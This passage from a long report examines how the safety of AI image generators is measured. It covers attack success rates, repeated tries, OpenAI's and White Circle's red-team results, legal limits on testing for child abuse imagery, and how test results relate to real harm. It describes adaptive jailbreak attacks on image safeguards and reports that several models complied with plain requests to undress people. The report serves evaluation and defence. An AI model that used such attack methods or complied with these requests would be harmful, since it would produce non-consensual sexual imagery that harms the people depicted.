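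Finally, people may understand both the rule and the picture but disagree about what is harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people from different demographic groups rate how harmful a generated image was to them and, separately, how harmful others would find it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), Latinx raters gave an average harm score of 0.81 for themselves and 1.20 for others. Raters who are asked only whether a picture is "harmful" may therefore disagree because they have different people in mind. Women also gave higher average scores than men for both kinds of harm. Non-White raters' scores still differed after the researchers removed images that depicted race or nationality, but the effect was small.

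Testers can separate these causes by having people rate the same pictures again, first with a better rubric and then with more context. If raters still disagree and their answers differ by group, more training is unlikely to resolve the disagreement and could just teach everyone the researchers' opinion. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the rule should follow. Until then, testers can report more than one rate. For example, if all three raters see a violation in 10 of 100 pictures, at least two see one in 18, and at least one does in 30, the violation rate is 10, 18 or 30 per cent, depending on how many raters must agree.

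## What an attack success rate counts

Even if testers agreed on which pictures break a rule, they could report very different attack success rates for the same product, because the rate also depends on what they count as one attempt and how many attempts they allow.

### One test, four rates

Suppose a program tries to get pictures of purple umbrellas from an image product. It uses each of four strategies in five conversations. In every conversation it sends five prompts and requests three pictures per prompt. Twelve of the 300 pictures contain a purple umbrella. They come from eight prompts in five conversations, which used two of the four strategies.

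| Unit | Successes | Total | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 12 | 300 | 4 |
| Prompt | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| Conversation | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Strategy | 2 | 4 | 50 |

All four rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to estimate how many forbidden pictures an attack would produce needs the rate per picture. The rates per prompt and per conversation are closer to how an attacker would judge success, since one good picture is usually enough. The rate per strategy shows the developer how many known approaches still work, although a strategy that worked once counts the same as one that works every time.

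News reports often omit the unit that an attack success rate counts. Infobae and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* both reported that White Circle's automated attack, RISE, succeeded in about 13 per cent of attempts. That figure is the share of prompts that worked on DALL·E 3, with three tries at a picture per prompt. If each successful prompt produced only one violating picture, the attack succeeded on 4.4 per cent of tries. On GPT-Image-2, a much newer model, 3.27 per cent of prompts worked.

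These figures also come from the stage in which the attacker reused its five best strategies. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the program kept shifting its budget towards whichever of the five was working. The rate therefore applies to an attacker who already knows what works. An attacker starting from nothing would do worse at first, as the lower rates from the search stage show.

### Repeated tries

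The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate if they are independent. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5 per cent and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. With 50 tries it is 92.3 per cent.

Real tries are rarely independent in this way, mainly because prompts differ. A request check that flags a prompt once will probably flag it again, so repeating the prompt gains little. The table compares three imaginary products that all produce a violation on 5 per cent of single tries.

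| Product | 1 try (%) | 3 tries (%) | 50 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 5% of the time | 5 | 14.3 | 92.3 |
| Half the prompts work 10% of the time, the rest never | 5 | 13.6 | 49.7 |
| One prompt in 20 always works, the rest never | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test with one try per prompt would rate these products as equally safe, but an attacker who kept trying would find the first far easier to break than the last. Putting the average p into the formula gives the highest of the three results, because it gives every prompt some chance of success.

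Tries can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account OpenAI suspends after several suspicious requests will do worse.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed the effect of uneven prompts in an experiment with two older language models from Meta. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under various settings that control how random the replies are. About 20 per cent of the requests succeeded on a single try, and more randomness hardly changed this except at the extreme. But it considerably raised the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Some requests that had practically never worked now worked occasionally, while many others worked less reliably.

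The number of tries can decide which attack looks best. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one text attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and another on 31 per cent. The researchers who ran the comparison had generated 392 replies per request for the first attack and picked the most promising, but had generated only one per request for the second. If each reply had only a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 independent replies would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

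A fair test of a new attack would compare it with simple repetition. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to one of the models 50 times each, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 elaborate attacks on the same model, also with about 50 tries, the best reached 88 per cent, but most stayed below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

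### The violations that Images 2.0 let through

OpenAI published enough counts from its test of Images 2.0 to calculate two rates for the pictures that its safeguards would have missed.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Violating pictures missed by the safeguards | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |
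| Missed, as a share of violating pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The share of all pictures measures how often someone who sends such prompts would receive a violating picture, and the two modes are practically equal on it. The share of violating pictures measures how well the safeguards work once the model has drawn something forbidden, and thinking mode does about three times worse on it.

The rates are linked, because the share of all pictures is the product of two others:

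missed / all = (violating / all) × (missed / violating)

Thinking mode produces violating pictures about a third as often, but the safeguards miss about three times as large a share of them, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Both may come from the training that teaches thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. If the model removes the obvious violations itself, those that remain are probably hard for both the model and the safeguards to recognise, so the safeguards could miss a larger share without having changed.

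A developer deciding where to improve the product needs the share of violating pictures. The share of all pictures is more relevant to a user's risk, but only for users whose prompts are as adversarial as OpenAI's.

The unit, pictures or prompts, matters here too. In standard mode there was one picture per prompt. Thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more, which gave an average of 2.2 pictures per prompt. The 58 missed pictures may come from 58 different prompts, which would be 1.9 per cent of all the prompts, or from fewer prompts, some of which failed more than once. OpenAI does not report which, so readers can't calculate a rate per prompt for thinking mode.

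### Ten judgements of one picture

An automated grader, using a high level of reasoning, judged each picture ten times, and all these counts rely on the consensus. Repetition helps with borderline pictures, on which the verdict could differ from one judgement to the next.

OpenAI does not explain how many judgements make a consensus, and the threshold can greatly affect the result. Suppose the grader flags a picture of a mauve umbrella 70 per cent of the time, and its judgements are independent. If six out of ten judgements are enough, the picture has an 85 per cent chance of counting as a violation. If all ten must agree, the chance is only 3 per cent. A stricter threshold would also leave mainly clear violations in the count, and the safeguards would probably catch a larger share of those.

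Repeating the judgement does not correct mistakes that the grader makes every time. If it always mistakes mauve for grey, it will be wrong all ten times. OpenAI's safeguards also rely on a reasoning model, which may make some of the same mistakes. A violating picture that neither model recognises as a violation counts as safe, so the real number of violations that got through could be higher than 27 or 58.

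### Refusing, blocking and transforming

An attack on an image product can fail in three ways. In a refusal, the product declines the request before the image model receives it. In a block, a safeguard stops the job later, after inspecting the image model's input or the finished picture. In a safe transformation, the product draws something harmless instead.

OpenAI sorted the outcomes of its adversarial prompts for Images 2.5 into three groups. The table shows the overall percentages for its two new models, the more precise Sunburst and the faster Flare.

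| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2 | 79.4 | 77.0 |
| Blocked, no picture shown | 23.1 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| Violating picture shown | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.09 |

Both new models gave a safe picture significantly more often than Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked significantly fewer requests. The table does not separate refusals from later blocks. A refusal shows that the product recognised the request, but if a finished picture is blocked, the model had already drawn something the safeguards classified as forbidden.

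A safe picture can have several causes too. The model may have changed the request deliberately or misunderstood it, or the request may never have been harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the last problem in a published set of text prompts. Of ten "harmful" prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In that text test, weak prompts inflated the attack success rate because the judge counted permissible answers as successes. If the judge assesses only the finished picture, weak prompts lower the rate because they rarely lead to a violation.

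Transformation also affects how severe the failures are. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluates seven models, including two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. According to the project's website, Nano Banana Pro tends to alter risky requests so that the picture is milder, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through in full. On one set of test prompts, 52 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40 per cent of Seedream 4.5's. Every unsafe picture counts the same in these rates, so they don't show that Seedream's failures tend to be more extreme.

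### Harmless requests

The strict standing instruction that stopped every political fake also blocked harmless requests. An attack success rate does not count those blocked requests, so it needs to be reported with a second rate that does. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not include that second rate.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 users want a purple umbrella, which the rules forbid, and that the safeguards stop 99 of them. If the safeguards also stop 1 per cent of everyone else, they turn away 999 users who did nothing wrong. About nine out of ten refusals would then be mistakes, even though the safeguards are right 99 per cent of the time for both groups.

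A useful test would include ordinary requests, such as a rainy street, and requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a yellow umbrella next to a purple door. Testers should also count needless transformations, because a count of refusals would miss a case where a user asks for a purple raincoat and gets a grey one.

A fall in blocks on adversarial prompts, like the one between Images 2.0 and 2.5, cannot replace such a test. The safeguards may have become more accurate, or the new models may have produced fewer violations to block.

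### Two verdicts on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare

After studying GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, White Circle tested their successors with RISE. EURweb, citing the news site Startup Fortune, reports an attack success rate of 7.8 per cent for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3 per cent for GPT-Image-2. The rate for Nano Banana 2.1 was 20.7 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI found no such deterioration in Flare in its own test.

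| | OpenAI, all subjects | OpenAI, sexual prompts | White Circle, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% | 7.8% |
| Its predecessor | 1.64% | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Prompts | The same for both models | The same for both models | Written by an attacker that adapts |
| Success | A violating picture shown | A violating picture shown | At least one of three pictures violates the rule |

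Both results can be true. OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks, so its test measured how the new model handles attacks that OpenAI already knew about. White Circle's test was adaptive, so it measured how easily an attacker can find ways past the safeguards. A developer can correct the weaknesses that a fixed set reveals, but the new model may introduce others that the set does not cover.

A fixed set of prompts can miss such weaknesses. In White Circle's original study, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 published prompts from DREAM, an earlier automated attack. According to their judge model, 0.8 per cent worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2. A tester with only those prompts would have found no weakness in GPT-Image-2, but the adaptive attacker succeeded with 3.27 per cent of its prompts.

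The number of tries explains part of the difference between the two tests' success rates. If OpenAI's 1.04 per cent for sexual prompts applied to each of three independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be 3.1 per cent, still less than half of White Circle's 7.8 per cent. The number of tries also does not explain why the two tests point in opposite directions.

OpenAI's test was also too small to rule out a real deterioration. Its percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, of which four produced a visible violation with Images 2.0 and two with Flare. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed. If the two models failed on different prompts, there were six of these, and a split at least as uneven as four to two would happen by chance more than two thirds of the time. Even a drop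 from four violations to none would not have been statistically significant, and an increase would have been significant only if Flare had produced at least ten. The test could therefore have missed a doubling of the rate, from about 2 to 4 per cent.

White Circle's comparison also has weaknesses. In the original study, the stage that produced the 3.3 per cent used 1,500 calls to the model, or about 500 prompts, so the rate represents roughly 16 successes. If the new test was the same size, 7.8 per cent would be about 39. Chance alone would rarely cause such a gap if the prompts were independent, but they came from only five strategies, so one lucky discovery could have raised Flare's whole rate. Several separate searches against each model would show how much the results vary.

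It is also unclear whether human reviewers confirmed the new figures. The 3.3 and 9.5 per cent for the older models include only pictures that reviewers had confirmed. EURweb mentions a judging method that White Circle calibrated against human reviewers, which could describe either the automated count or the confirmed one. If the new figures are automated counts, the right comparisons are with the older models' automated figures, 5.06 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 15.8 per cent for Nano Banana 2. The increases would then be much smaller, and with about 500 prompts per model, chance could explain the increase for Flare.

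OpenAI and White Circle may also have tested different products. OpenAI tested its complete safety stack, including the checks a language model makes before generation. White Circle's original study used OpenAI's developer interface, where customers can choose stricter or more permissive moderation. The study used the stricter level for its main results, but the interface's checks may still differ from those in ChatGPT.

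White Circle offers two explanations for the deterioration, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including those in an attack, or developers may have put more effort into capability than into safety. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and OpenAI and Google had not commented on the results. To separate the effect of the model from that of the attacker, White Circle could test GPT-Image-2 and Flare with the strategies it found for each. If Flare failed more often with both sets, the difference would be unlikely to come from a luckier search.

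Neither test covers Images 2.6, the current version, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among all similar patients. Two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Two-year survival with one treatment, for example, should not be compared with three-year survival with another. For image tests, these conditions raise four practical questions, and sample size raises a fifth.

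| Question | OpenAI: Flare and Images 2.0 | White Circle: Flare and GPT-Image-2 | Flare in the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the unit and the number of tries the same? | Yes | Yes, according to EURweb | No |
| Did the attacker want the same things? | Yes, the prompts were identical | Yes, nudity in both cases | No |
| Were access and budget the same? | Apparently | Unknown | No |
| Is the judge equally accurate for both? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
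| Are there enough cases? | Too few to notice a doubling for sexual prompts | Perhaps, but from few strategies | Irrelevant, as the rates measure different things |

Even when the same judge scores attacks on two systems, it can make different errors on each, as in Fiedler's experiment with biology questions. These errors can distort the comparison even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs from each, yet the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

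Even two figures from the same developer for the same product may not be comparable. In OpenAI's April test, 0.87 per cent of the pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode were violations that its safeguards would have missed. In September, when Images 2.0 served as the baseline for the new models, the figure was 1.64 per cent. Flare, one of the new models, did slightly better on the same prompts, at 1.41 per cent, but would look worse than Images 2.0 if compared with the April figure.

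Kharlapenko has complained that there are no agreed minimum standards for testing image generators, Infobae reports. If testers published a record of every try, with its strategy, conversation, prompt, outcome and verdict, readers could calculate whichever rate they need, and a standard would not have to prescribe a single unit. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to correct an unfair comparison afterwards without such detailed records. They had to run their own experiments because the existing data were not detailed enough. Records for image products could leave out the pictures and the wording of successful attacks, which other people could misuse, and readers could still recalculate a rate.

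## Images that testers may not lawfully make

Every success rate so far comes from pictures that a model produced and someone then judged. Testers can't work this way with sexual images of children, because each successful attack would create illegal material. As a result, probably the most serious category of harmful image has the least direct evidence. Researchers usually leave it out, as Leng and colleagues did in their test of hateful comics.

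Outside researchers who use ordinary accounts run a risk even when the safeguards work, because their attempts would look just like an offender's. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who tries to generate child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects these reports in the United States.

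### What the law forbids and permits

In the United States, it is illegal to possess or create child sexual abuse material. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI concludes that it is also illegal to test a model with such material, even if the material is simulated. The company supports a New York bill that would protect responsible work on detecting and preventing AI-generated abuse images. A state law could protect testers only from state charges, because the federal prohibition would still apply. This is OpenAI's own reading of the law, and the company has an interest in being free to test. But a developer that reads the law this way is unlikely to run the test and wait for a court to decide.

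The United Kingdom has gone further towards permitting tests, though its law already treats synthetic pictures much like photographs. One offence covers "pseudo-photographs" (images that appear to be photographs), and another covers certain other images of children, such as drawings. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson says it may be unclear which offence applies to a highly realistic picture with visibly artificial features. Testers can't assume such a picture is lawful, since a cartoon may be illegal too.

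The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, according to a summary by the law firm DWF (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The table shows the provisions that matter most to testers and their status in the official text of late August 2026.

| Section | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create sexual images of children | Not in force |
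| 99 | Makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating intimate images of people | In force since 29 June |
| 111 and 112 | Let ministers create a defence for authorised testers, and list the offences it can cover | In force since 29 June |
| 248 | Lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services | In force since 29 April |

Section 111 is in force, but the August text only gives ministers the power to create a defence through regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. Until both steps are complete, a tester has no defence under section 111.

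The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, as possible testers. Government departments could also run tests. The defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. Hanson (2025) adds in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it extends to advice on grooming, so it also matters for models that answer in text. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promises "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards, but the regulations will have to set out the details.

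Other parts of the Act give developers more reason to test. Anyone charged under section 99 has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. Test results would be obvious evidence of this. Section 248 lets ministers make AI services responsible for illegal content the services generate. Ministers must publish draft regulations or report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026. If those duties take effect before the first authorisations are granted, developers will have to stop their services from generating images that they are not allowed to test for.

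European Union bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A ban does not by itself permit testers to make such images. Whether a tester commits a crime also depends on each member state's criminal law.

### Counting refusals

Developers can test some safeguards without generating any images. They disconnect the image model, send written requests to the safeguards that normally screen requests before they reach it, and count the refusals.

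Suppose the law bars everyone, including testers, from drawing a purple umbrella. A developer disconnects the image model and sends 1,000 written requests for one, and the safeguards refuse 990. If the model had been connected, the other ten requests might have produced purple umbrellas, but the model might have drawn yellow ones instead, or the check on the finished picture might have stopped all ten. The test therefore shows that at most 1 per cent of these requests would have produced a forbidden picture.

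That limit applies only to the requests in the test. It does not cover a conversation that reaches the umbrella through several harmless edits, or a prompt like Mindgard's that names no forbidden subject.

OpenAI had to generate the pictures to work out how many violations the request check in Images 2.0 missed. Testers cannot do the same calculation for images that they may not lawfully generate.

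Outside testers also can't disconnect the image model in a developer's product, so if the product fails to refuse a request, they receive the picture. Even this limited test therefore needs the developer's cooperation.

### Testing the detectors

There are two ways to detect abuse images. Hash matching reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It can recognise a known picture that someone has resized or compressed, but not a newly generated one. For new material, developers need a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse.

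OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends classifiers from Google and from Thorn, an American child protection organisation. It warns that OpenAI's general moderation tool is no substitute, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

A developer can measure a detector's false alarms with lawful pictures, such as family photographs from the beach or medical illustrations. Measuring recall requires running the detector on real abuse images. An organisation legally allowed to hold these images could run the test on its own computers and return only the counts, so the developer would never receive a picture.

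In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation would be an obvious candidate. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says the foundation is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the government's Child Abuse Image Database. Its staff have graded more than two million images from the database, and such grades could serve as the human labels for a test.

The result would still be uncertain for a new image model, because the database comes from police investigations and may look quite different from what the model would produce. NudeNet's error rates, for example, varied greatly between pictures from Leonardo.ai and DALL·E 3. Testers could add synthetic images that the police have seized, but these would come from whatever models offenders were using. A detector test also does not measure how often a model would produce an illegal picture.

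Little is public about how well these detectors work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results. It suggests that makers should report performance separately for photographs and AI-generated images. By 24 November 2026, OpenAI had listed a "CSAM Image Classifier Model Card" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) among the updates on its safety page. To be useful to other developers, such a card should also give the false alarm rate on lawful pictures of children and identify who supplied the labels.

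The need for these figures will grow. Ofcom plans to require certain services to detect previously unknown abuse images automatically, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. If Parliament approves, the duty will take effect from early 2027.

### Examining the training data

Developers can also search a model's training data for abuse images. OpenAI says it removes such material so that its models do not learn to produce it, and that it reports confirmed cases to the authorities.

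A search of the training data finds only images that the detectors recognise, so it can miss new material, as other uses of those detectors can. Even if the data is clean, a model may still be able to produce abuse images, because image models can combine things they have learned separately. For example, a model can draw a raccoon in a lab coat even if its training data contains no such picture.

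If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also train it further. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, reports that offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Testers cannot tell from the original training data what such a model can do afterwards.

### The argument for an exemption

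The case for letting testers make these images has five premises:

1. Image models can produce sexual images of children, and the images harm real children.
2. Developers need to know whether their safeguards prevent this.
3. They cannot find out well enough without trying to produce the images.
4. The law forbids them to try, or makes it too risky.
5. Authorised tests under strict conditions would prevent more harm than they cause.

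If all five are true, the law should exempt authorised testers.

There is good evidence for the first premise. The UK government reports that offenders make synthetic images of children they know and of existing victims, and use AI images to groom and blackmail children. The second is hard to dispute. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) supports the fourth. It says the law blocks companies from testing or exposes them to significant legal risk, which agrees with OpenAI's account of American law. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third and fifth premises.

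Substitute tests can find faults. If ten of 1,000 forbidden requests get past the refusals, the developer can repair the filter without seeing what the model would have drawn. It is harder to estimate how often all the safeguards together fail. A developer might multiply the share of violations that the request check misses by the share that the picture check misses.

OpenAI's general test of Images 2.0 shows how accurate such estimates could be. In thinking mode, the two checks missed 52.2 and 23.1 per cent of violations. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 12.1 per cent missed by both, close to the measured 12.5 per cent. In standard mode, the estimate is 2.9 per cent, but the measured figure was 3.9 per cent, about a third higher, because the two checks tended to miss the same pictures.

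So the estimate can be fairly good, but only a direct test can show when it is too low. For illegal images, the developer would also lack an exact figure for the request check, since that too depends on generated pictures. The third premise is therefore convincing for confirming that a product is safe, but much less so for finding things to repair.

**Would tests harm victims again?** A generated picture could resemble a real child, including one whose abuse images ended up in the training data. Software could limit the harm by judging each picture and deleting it before anyone saw it, but a survivor might still object that the picture was made at all. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* says that such material "further commodifies victims’ suffering", yet the foundation supports authorised testing. Its support matters because it deals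 with these images every day, although it could also become an authorised tester.

Material made during testing could leak, because testing software often stores pictures in its logs by default, as Inspect does. The record of which requests succeeded may be even more dangerous than the pictures, because an offender could use it to make more. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the UK government plans to set up a group to protect sensitive data and prevent leaks. Each additional tester would still add another place from which material could escape.

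The risk that offenders could pose as testers is a serious objection to a general defence for research, which anyone could claim after an arrest. The objection is weaker against the British scheme, because a tester needs authorisation in advance. An offender might still work for an authorised organisation, and the UK government acknowledges that a tester could seriously breach the conditions. Ministers can make such breaches a criminal offence, but the only penalty is a fine, while the new offence in section 72 carries up to five years in prison. The regulations should therefore make clear that a tester who breaks important conditions also loses the defence.

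Despite these objections, there is a reasonable case for a narrow exemption that lets a few organisations test complete products once the substitutes no longer reveal faults. The case for exempting every developer is weaker, because each additional tester raises the risk of leaks, and the substitutes already reveal many of the faults. The Act permits either approach. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations.

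The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners say more needs to be done. One gap is that section 111 permits tests but does not require them, so a developer that does not want to know the results can choose not to apply.

### Real people and consent

It has also been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Because the offence covers requests, even a test that only counts refusals might break the law if it names a real person. The new testing defence can cover both acts once ministers have put it into effect.

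Adults can consent, however, so testers can recruit volunteers. A volunteer needs to know what kinds of pictures the model might produce, who will see them and when the testers will delete them. If the test uses a commercial product, the volunteer's photographs also go to the company that runs it, which may keep copies that the testers can't delete. Consent to a picture in a swimsuit does not cover a nude, so the test should stop if the model goes further than the volunteer agreed to.

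Volunteers can't replace public figures in every test. A product may refuse to draw a famous politician because it recognises the name or face, and a test with an unknown volunteer would not measure that safeguard. Invented faces avoid the need for consent but have the same limitation, and they may still resemble a real person.

Non-intimate political fakes are easier to test, and Choi and colleagues tested them. The pictures could still mislead people if they leaked, so testers should store them as carefully as other harmful output.

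### The effect on testers

People usually have to review the images, and those that show abuse or extreme violence can distress them. The UK government's planned group would also support researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology. OpenAI advises developers to train and support their reviewers and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure.

Limiting raters' exposure can make the measurements worse. Suppose an automated judge flags 100 pictures. Having three people rate each one takes 300 viewings. Having one person rate all 100 and a second rate only the 20 doubtful ones takes 120, but leaves the other 80 without a second opinion. The testers then can't calculate how well raters agree across the whole set or notice a mistake that the first rater made with confidence.

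A sensible compromise is to have several people rate a small sample first and, if they agree well, to use one rater for the rest. Testers can also blur a picture or show it in black and white if the rater can still apply the rule. Raters should be free to stop at any time without giving a reason. If many do, testers should expect fewer labels than planned and less certain results.

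## From a test result to harm in use

An attack success rate describes what happened in a test, but people often read it as a measure of risk. To conclude that a product with a high success rate is likely to cause a lot of harm, one has to accept five premises:

1. The requests in the test resemble the requests people make.
2. Attackers outside the test try as hard as the tester did.
3. The system in the test is the system people use.
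4. A violation causes harm.
5. People who fail with this product have no easier tool.

If a premise is false, the rate can overstate or understate the risk. For example, attackers who try harder than the tester will succeed more often. The best evidence on these premises concerns sexual images of real people who did not consent to them.

### What people ask for

Outside researchers rarely see what users ask an image model to do. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected such requests for *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), its study of Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models, and it also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that anyone can try in a browser. AI Forensics set up several image-editing Spaces and recorded what users submitted. Every user got an error message instead of a picture.

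In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They sorted them with a vision-language model and checked a subset by hand. Of all the requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those (roughly 655, or about 61 per cent of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95 per cent of these cases. About 53 requests (6.7 per cent of the sexual ones) targeted a minor. The other 27 per cent of all requests were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background.

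Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content. That may be right for similar Spaces, but not for image products in general. People whose requests ChatGPT has refused have a reason to look for a tool without safeguards, while those who want to remove a background can use almost any editing tool. The share of sexual requests in ChatGPT could therefore be far lower. The researchers also recorded no accounts or addresses, so the 655 requests could have come from 600 people or from 60 who reworded them after each error.

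These requests differ from those in many tests. Most users wanted to alter an existing photograph, whereas White Circle's attack on DALL·E 3 used written prompts for new pictures. Recognisable people such as celebrities appeared in only 3.6 per cent of the requests. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual fakes on the forum 4chan, 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities. The researchers say earlier work overlooked these people because they are scattered, their pictures do not spread far and they get little public attention. A test that uses only famous faces could give a misleading result for them, since a safeguard that works by recognising celebrities would not protect them.

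### What testers look for

The instructions testers receive influence which requests they try. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier tests and attack methods. Some instructions only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others described a single area of risk in detail.

The researchers then measured the effect of such differences on text models. They adapted five instructions that organisations had written for human testers to three kinds of harm, naming each harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model, which produced 100 attacks per version for each of five targets.

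Attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1 per cent when they named a narrower one and 17.3 per cent when they named a specific act. The effect of specificity varied between targets. Attacks succeeded against one well-protected model 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent of the time when they were more specific, probably because the more explicit attacks triggered refusals.

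Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, at 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent. These two comparisons are less reliable because the examples and definitions came with particular templates, and something else about those templates may have made the difference.

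Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model by a factor of 1.31. From a starting rate of 17 per cent, the first would raise the rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21. The kind of harm sought therefore mattered nearly as much as the model tested. The effect could be quite different when people test image products, since this experiment involved neither people nor images. A report on such testing should still describe the testers' instructions, because a test with no requests for forged tickets cannot show that a model refuses to make them.

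### How hard people try

An attacker may need hundreds of tries to get one forbidden picture from a well-protected product, but only one try with some other tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces by giving each a picture of an AI-generated person and one plain request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied. Nine models are too few to estimate a precise rate, but someone who wants such a picture needs only one model that complies.

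When a product refuses a request, the harm depends largely on whether the user gives up. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States for *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had made sexual fakes most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, but 22 per cent wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12 per cent did it for money.

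Infobae describes a study that Google released in July 2026, apparently based on the same survey. About a third of the people who admitted making such images said they were experimenting, and 20 per cent said they did it for fun or as a joke. The study concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

It seems plausible that a person's motive affects how persistent they are. Someone who is only curious may stop after one refusal, while someone who wants revenge is more likely to reword the request or find another tool. The success rate of a single plain request is the relevant figure for the curious person, and the rate after many tries is the relevant one for the person who wants revenge. Motives are only indirect evidence of persistence, though. Developers could measure it from their own records by counting how often users try again after a refusal.

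### Grok in January 2026

Around the start of 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could estimate the scale of the problem from the pictures instead of from a test.

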